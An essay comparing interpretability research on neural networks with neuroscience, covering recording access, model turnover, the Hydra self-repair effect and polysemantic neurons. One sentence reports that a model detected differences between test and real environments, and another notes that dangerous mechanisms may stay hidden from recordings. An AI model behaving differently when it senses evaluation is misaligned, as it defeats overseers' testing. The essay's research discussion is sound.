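Mineault and colleagues reported in November 2024 that neuroscientists could record almost every neuron at once only in worms and zebrafish. The best recordings from mice covered up to a million neurons. Interpretability researchers can record every neuron in an artificial network on millions of inputs, without noise, and return to the same neurons the next day.

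Researchers need an artificial network's weights to record its internal activity, and companies often keep the weights of their strongest models private. Even with the weights, researchers can record activity only on the inputs they try. If a model has a vocabulary of 50,000 tokens, there are about 10⁴⁷ possible prompts of just ten tokens. A mechanism that operates only in rare circumstances could therefore stay inactive in every recording.

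*Visualizing Weights* points out that a network's file gives the sign and strength of every weight, which a connectome does not. But a single weight is usually one step on a longer path. In a language model, each component adds its output to a running total that all later components can read. A neuron in layer 5 can therefore affect one in layer 20 directly or through components in between.

Ahmad, Seth and Sankarapu (2026), in *Every Ablation Is a Dose*, tested how much can be learned about such influences from the weights alone. In four language models, they compared what certain important neurons add to the running total with what later components read from it. A closer match generally meant a stronger influence in experiments, with rank correlations between 0.55 and 0.82. But they had to intervene in the network to learn whether one component helped or opposed another, because their measure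 did not distinguish the two.

Interventions on artificial networks are quick and do no lasting damage. *Interpretability vs Neuroscience* describes researchers who wrote a large part of an image network from scratch and spliced it into the original. Researchers can also start with an image of random noise and adjust it until a particular neuron responds strongly. If a complete dog's head appears, the neuron probably detects dogs' heads, but if only an eye appears, it probably detects eyes. This is harder with text, because researchers can't change one word gradually into another as they can with the colour of a pixel.

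### Variation, turnover and size

Two laboratories with copies of the same network can study the same neuron. Olah and his collaborators describe unit 4c:447 of the image network InceptionV1 as a car detector. Worm researchers can similarly find the neuron AVD in almost any worm. But in a network trained from a different random start, the unit with the same number may do something else. The numbering is arbitrary, because exchanging two units in a layer, along with all their connections, leaves the network's behaviour unchanged.

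Trott (2025), in *Toward a Theory of Generalizability in LLM Mechanistic Interpretability Research*, asks what would justify applying a finding about one language model to another. He studied attention heads that attend to the previous token, using nine training runs for each of four sizes of the Pythia model. These heads tended to appear after about 1,000 training steps, or 2 billion tokens, in all four sizes. A single curve based on the training step explained 95 percent of the variation in how strongly the leading head attended to the previous token. The heads' positions varied considerably more, especially between models of different sizes.

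Researchers could use an atlas of such heads to learn what to look for in a new model and when in training it should appear, but they would still have to find it. Trott also studied a very simple and useful behaviour in models with at most 410 million weights. More unusual mechanisms, including the dangerous ones, may vary more.

AI models are replaced quickly, and biologists have never faced a problem like this. The worm diagram of 1986 is still useful because worms have hardly changed since. Anthropic published its feature dictionaries for Claude 3 Sonnet in May 2024, and by 2026 it was assessing Claude Sonnet 5. The study Ahmad and colleagues published in October 2026 compared four models from 2024 and also used GPT-2 Small, from 2019. If mapping a network took ten years, as the first worm connectome did, hardly anyone would still be using that network when the map was finished.

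Model turnover is less of a problem when a new model is trained from an old one. Ahmad's team found the same interactions between components in the four models before and after their extra training to follow instructions. Researchers can also reuse their methods when they can't reuse a map. But a safety inspector has to understand each new model before people start using it, so the whole process has to finish within weeks or months.

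Size makes complete reverse engineering harder. The male fly's connectome has about 125 million connections. A language model with 7 billion weights, which is small by current standards, has 56 times as many, although a weight isn't equivalent to a synapse. Mineault and colleagues estimated in 2024 that the largest language models were still at least a hundred times smaller than the human brain, but nobody has mapped a human brain.

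One of Olah's six advantages was that networks could be small. Image networks reuse the same weights at every position in a picture, so the early visual layers of InceptionV1 have only about 1,000 distinct neurons, which a few people could study in full. The first visual area of the human brain has about 150 million neurons. Language models also reuse their weights at every position in a text, but a large one still has millions of distinct neurons.

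### When later layers compensate

Redundancy misleads interpretability researchers, as it misled the biologists who removed one gene at a time. In *The Hydra Effect*, McGrath, Rahtz and colleagues (2023) studied a 7-billion-weight version of DeepMind's Chinchilla as it completed 1,209 factual prompts, such as one about which sport Honus Wagner played. They disabled one layer at a time by replacing its output with the output it gave on a different prompt, and used 15 replacements to average out chance differences. They then measured the logit of the model's preferred answer, which is its score before the model converts scores into probabilities.

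The researchers measured each layer's importance in two ways. The direct effect is what the layer itself adds to the score. The total effect is how far the score falls when the layer is disabled and later layers run on the changed input. For most prompts and layers, the total effect was smaller than the direct effect, although one would expect it to be at least as large, since disabling a layer should also disrupt the layers that depend on it.

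When a layer in the middle of the network was disabled, later layers made up for about 70 percent of the lost score. For example, disabling a layer that contributed 10 points to the answer's score would lower the final score by only about 3. Some of the recovery came from a later attention layer that contributed more than usual. The rest came from layers that normally lower the score of the leading answer and now lowered it less. The compensation was most predictable at layer 23 of 32, where the size of the layer's direct effect explained 92 percent of the variation in compensation.

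Some researchers had attributed such backups to dropout, a training method that switches off parts of a network at random so that it learns to work without them. But the developers had trained this model without dropout. McGrath and colleagues suggest that even without dropout, training may occasionally break components, which would favour networks that can tolerate the damage, but they call this conjecture.

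Researchers can disable one layer of an artificial network while holding every other layer at its normal values, which prevents the other layers from compensating and reveals the disabled layer's direct effect. Biologists can't stop the rest of a cell from reacting when they delete a gene. This method doesn't help when two components each do the whole job all the time. In that case researchers have to disable both, as with paired genes.

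Ahmad and colleagues dispute that the network repairs itself. They argue that the apparent self-repair has a single explanation, that the compensating components were already opposing the disabled one in the normal network. The most systematic earlier study had concluded that self-repair was noisy and unlikely to have one explanation.

To test this, they had the four models judge whether statements were true or false. In each model, one or two neurons accounted for just over half of the total effect on the verdict. The researchers changed the signal in these neurons gradually instead of simply deleting it. They called the strength of the signal λ, with 1 for its normal value, 0 for no information about truth, and −1 for the value it would have had for the opposite statement. They then measured E, how much another component contributed to the correct verdict, and fitted a straight line:

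E = own + γλ

Here "own" is what the component contributes when λ is 0, and γ is how strongly it responds to the signal. Suppose own is 1 and γ is −2. In the normal network λ is 1, so the component contributes −1 and slightly weakens the correct verdict. Removing the signal sets λ to 0 and raises the contribution to 1. The component follows the same rule in both cases, even though the change can look as if it switched on to compensate.

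Of 81 later components, 68 responded reliably to the signal. Of these, 52 opposed it (γ was negative), as in the example, and 16 reinforced it. Lines fitted at three strengths also predicted the contributions at intermediate strengths reasonably well, with R² between 0.65 and 0.91 depending on the model.

If this holds generally, compensation will be much easier to deal with in networks than in cells, because researchers could measure γ once and correct for it. The evidence so far comes mainly from one true-or-false task, and the researchers selected components whose outputs favour or suppress words for truth and falsehood. The relationship also stops being linear when the signal goes far beyond its normal range. The Chinchilla experiment disabled whole layers, so it may involve other mechanisms, although McGrath's team also found roughly linear compensation.

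### Parts without names or clear boundaries

Biologists could not explain many of the minimal cell's genes, but they knew where each one began and ended. Researchers studying an artificial network have to decide what its parts are before they can name them. McGrath and colleagues write that they know their model "with complete certainty", down to individual weights, but that the weights have no obvious meaning. They worked with whole layers because the correct unit was unclear, and said that layers were probably too coarse.

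Comparing related networks also helps less than comparing the minimal cell's unknown proteins with their relatives did. Mineault and colleagues note that artificial networks have no true inheritance, so researchers would have to rework such comparisons substantially.

Neurons may also be better units of analysis in brains than in artificial networks. Whittington and Dorrell (2026), in *How much neuroscience does a neuroscientist need to know?*, argue that single neurons are easier to interpret because of simple biological limits, such as that firing rates can't be negative and that firing uses energy.

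A two-neuron example shows why this could matter. Suppose one concept produces the activity (1, 0) and another produces (0, 1), so each neuron stands for one concept. Rotating both by 45 degrees gives (0.71, 0.71) and (−0.71, 0.71), and each neuron now responds to both concepts. An artificial network can reverse the rotation in its next set of weights and produce the same output, so the task doesn't favour either version. But a real neuron could produce the negative value only by firing steadily at rest and then falling silent. This would waste energy, so a brain has a reason to use the unrotated version.

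Artificial neurons that use ReLU can't have negative outputs either, but the running total between layers can be negative, and ordinary training doesn't penalise activity. Engineers could add such limits. Mineault and colleagues recommend building networks that are sparse, modular or laid out in space, partly because neighbouring neurons in the brain often do similar things. Gao's models with few connections are a step in this direction. But the evidence is mixed, because Bricken and colleagues found that neurons still had several meanings even when very few could be active at once. Adding these limits to new networks also wouldn't make the models that companies have already trained easier to understand.

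### A perfect simulation from the start

Henry Markram wanted to build a working copy of a brain. The developers of a neural network have an exact working copy as soon as training ends, because the network is a program that anyone with the file can run. They can already run the controlled experiments that an exact brain simulation would allow. Olah concludes that researchers have, in principle, everything they need to understand a network by reasoning through it.

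The simulation covers only the network. A model used as an agent also depends on websites, other programs and the people who instruct it. A test environment can differ from these in ways the model detects, as Anthropic found with Claude Sonnet 4.5.

Sceptics can accept everything Olah says about access and still doubt his optimism. If researchers have all the data and still can't explain a network, better recordings won't give them an explanation. Neuroscientists were in this situation with the simulated microprocessor. *From Prediction to Understanding* (2025) compares the situation to Ptolemy's astronomy, which predicted the positions of the planets with circles moving on other circles around the Earth. Even perfect predictions from such a system would not have revealed why planets move as they do.

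Progress so far gives the sceptics some support. *Understanding Large Language Models* (2026) concludes that current methods typically explain only a narrow subset of a model's capabilities, prompts or neurons, and that the field "still lags far behind its aspirations". Researchers had full access to the models they studied, so missing data can't be the main reason for the slow progress. But the same review calls the field young, and several years of slow progress don't show that the problem is insoluble.

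Full access does let researchers find out which methods work. In *Testing the Tools of Systems Neuroscience on Artificial Neural Networks*, Lindsay (2022) observes that neuroscientists have little evidence that their standard tools quickly find what they are looking for, and proposes trying the tools on artificial networks first. The two fields already share several tools. For example, the linear probes that interpretability researchers use are essentially the same as a method for reading patterns in brain scans. Researchers can check a tool's answers about an artificial network against its weights, and any errors can't be due to noisy recordings.

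Olah made a related argument to neuroscientists at the 2026 Cosyne conference, according to an attendee's account, *What's going on in computational neuroscience nowadays?* (2026). He said that language models are easier to study than brains, so if people can't figure out the models, they probably can't figure out the brain either. Neuroscientists' failure to explain the brain is much weaker evidence that language models can't be explained, because nobody has ever had a complete recording of a human brain to work from.
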